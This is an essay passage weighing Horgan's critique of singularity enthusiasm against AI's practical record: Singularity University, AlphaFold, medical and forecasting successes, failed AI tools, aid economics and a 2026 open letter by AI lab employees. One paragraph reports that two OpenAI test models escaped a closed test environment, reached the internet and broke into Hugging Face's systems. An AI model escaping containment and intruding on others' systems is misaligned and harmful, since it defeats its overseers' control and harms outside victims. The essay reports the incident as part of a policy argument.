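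Kurzweil has tried to work on global problems without giving up the singularity. In 2008 he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University to train leaders to use fast-improving technologies on "humanity's grand challenges". It occupied part of a NASA research centre in California, and Google's founders helped to set it up, as Horgan noted in his Scientific American column. For ten weeks each summer, students learned about new technologies and planned companies that might help large numbers of people. One company, Matternet, set out to deliver goods by drone where roads are poor, and has since carried medical samples between hospitals in Switzerland and the United States. Another, Getaround, let people rent out their own cars, and closed its American business in 2025.

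Singularity University began turning itself into a for-profit company around 2012, and Google later stopped its grant of $1.5 million a year. By 2018 some teachers were complaining about the emphasis on profit. The school now runs five-day courses for executives, and in August 2025 it launched digital courses for people who can't attend in person. Its history shows that some believers took the problems Horgan raised seriously, but it is hard to find independent evidence that the programme did much to solve them.

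DeepMind is a better example for Messerly. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met an important early investor, Peter Thiel, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, one of the gatherings that Horgan had compared to a revival meeting. The company later built AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Determining the shape in a laboratory could take months or years. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Without the summit, it might have come later or from someone else. David Baker's group in Seattle had a program nearly as good by the summer of 2021, though the group had learned from DeepMind's presentation of AlphaFold the previous autumn.

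AI has also helped people more directly. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI detected 29 percent more breast cancers and did 44 percent fewer scan readings. In 2025 India's government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, who can use them to decide when to plant. A drug that researchers designed with AI seemed to improve breathing in people with a fatal lung disease, although the trial had only 71 patients and lasted twelve weeks.

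Some AI projects aimed at these problems have also failed. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers in Michigan found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Another group reviewed 62 studies of AI systems that diagnosed Covid-19 or predicted its course from chest images, and judged none of the systems fit for clinical use. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 new materials, but outside chemists who examined the data concluded that none of them was new.

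All of these systems are narrow. A program that reads mammograms can't design its own successor, and its developers don't need to believe in an intelligence explosion to build it. The results are good evidence that AI research can help with disease and poverty, which counts against Horgan's second premise if he meant AI in general. They are much weaker evidence for pursuing superintelligence.

For several of the problems on Horgan's list, a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle. Deaths from AIDS fell from about 2.1 million in 2004 to about 630,000 in 2024, largely because donors and governments paid to bring existing drugs to people in poor countries. In a 2024 trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 women who received a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV became infected. Most people at risk now lack someone to pay for the injections. By contrast, nobody knows how to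 cure Alzheimer's disease at any price, and a machine that outdid the best biologists could make an enormous difference.

Waiting for a superintelligence to solve such problems would also allow preventable deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. If a superintelligence ended malaria in 2040, more than eight million people would have died of it by then at the present rate, and bed nets could have saved many of them.

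### A problem in its own right

Many people who work on advanced AI now argue that superintelligence belongs on Horgan's list of problems, an argument he did not consider. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for jointly pacing the work. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

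Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reads the AI lab employees' open letter as a call to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it more closely and points out that the signatories asked only for the means to slow down later. People who disagree about how near the danger is could therefore all sign it.

The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident complicates the division between real present harms and hypothetical future ones, because a loss of control that sceptics had called speculative had a real victim. It was not an intelligence explosion, however, and Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst, Brian Jackson, who didn't think the singularity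 had arrived.

Critics doubt that the industry means what it says. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, sees a mixture of "competing interests, legitimate worries, and hubristic predictions". Some evidence supports this view. Sam Altman said that society might need time to "harden" against the new systems days after he called superintelligence "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" and said he was excited to get to work on it. Employees of Google and Meta signed the letter in July, yet in October Google's spending plans for the year were unchanged and Meta had raised the lower end of its planned range. However, people who profit from a technology can still be right that it is dangerous.

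If the signatories are right, Horgan's advice applies to some of them more strongly than he intended. An engineer who may be building something nobody can control has a better reason to change jobs than one who is wasting her time on a fantasy. She may answer that less careful people would take her place. That could be true, but her competitors could all give the same reason for staying.

People who work on preventing a catastrophe have a stronger reply to Horgan. *Big bang, low bar* defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much to spend. Bed nets provide a rough benchmark. They save a life for around $5,000, so a billion dollars saves about 200,000 people. Human extinction would kill 8.3 billion. Counting only people alive today, a billion dollars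 of safety research would do as much good as the nets if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 40,000.

That is a small reduction, and a far smaller one would be enough for anyone who also counts future generations. But while randomised trials have measured the effect of nets, nobody has measured how safety research affects the chance of extinction. Some of it may even raise that chance by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development.
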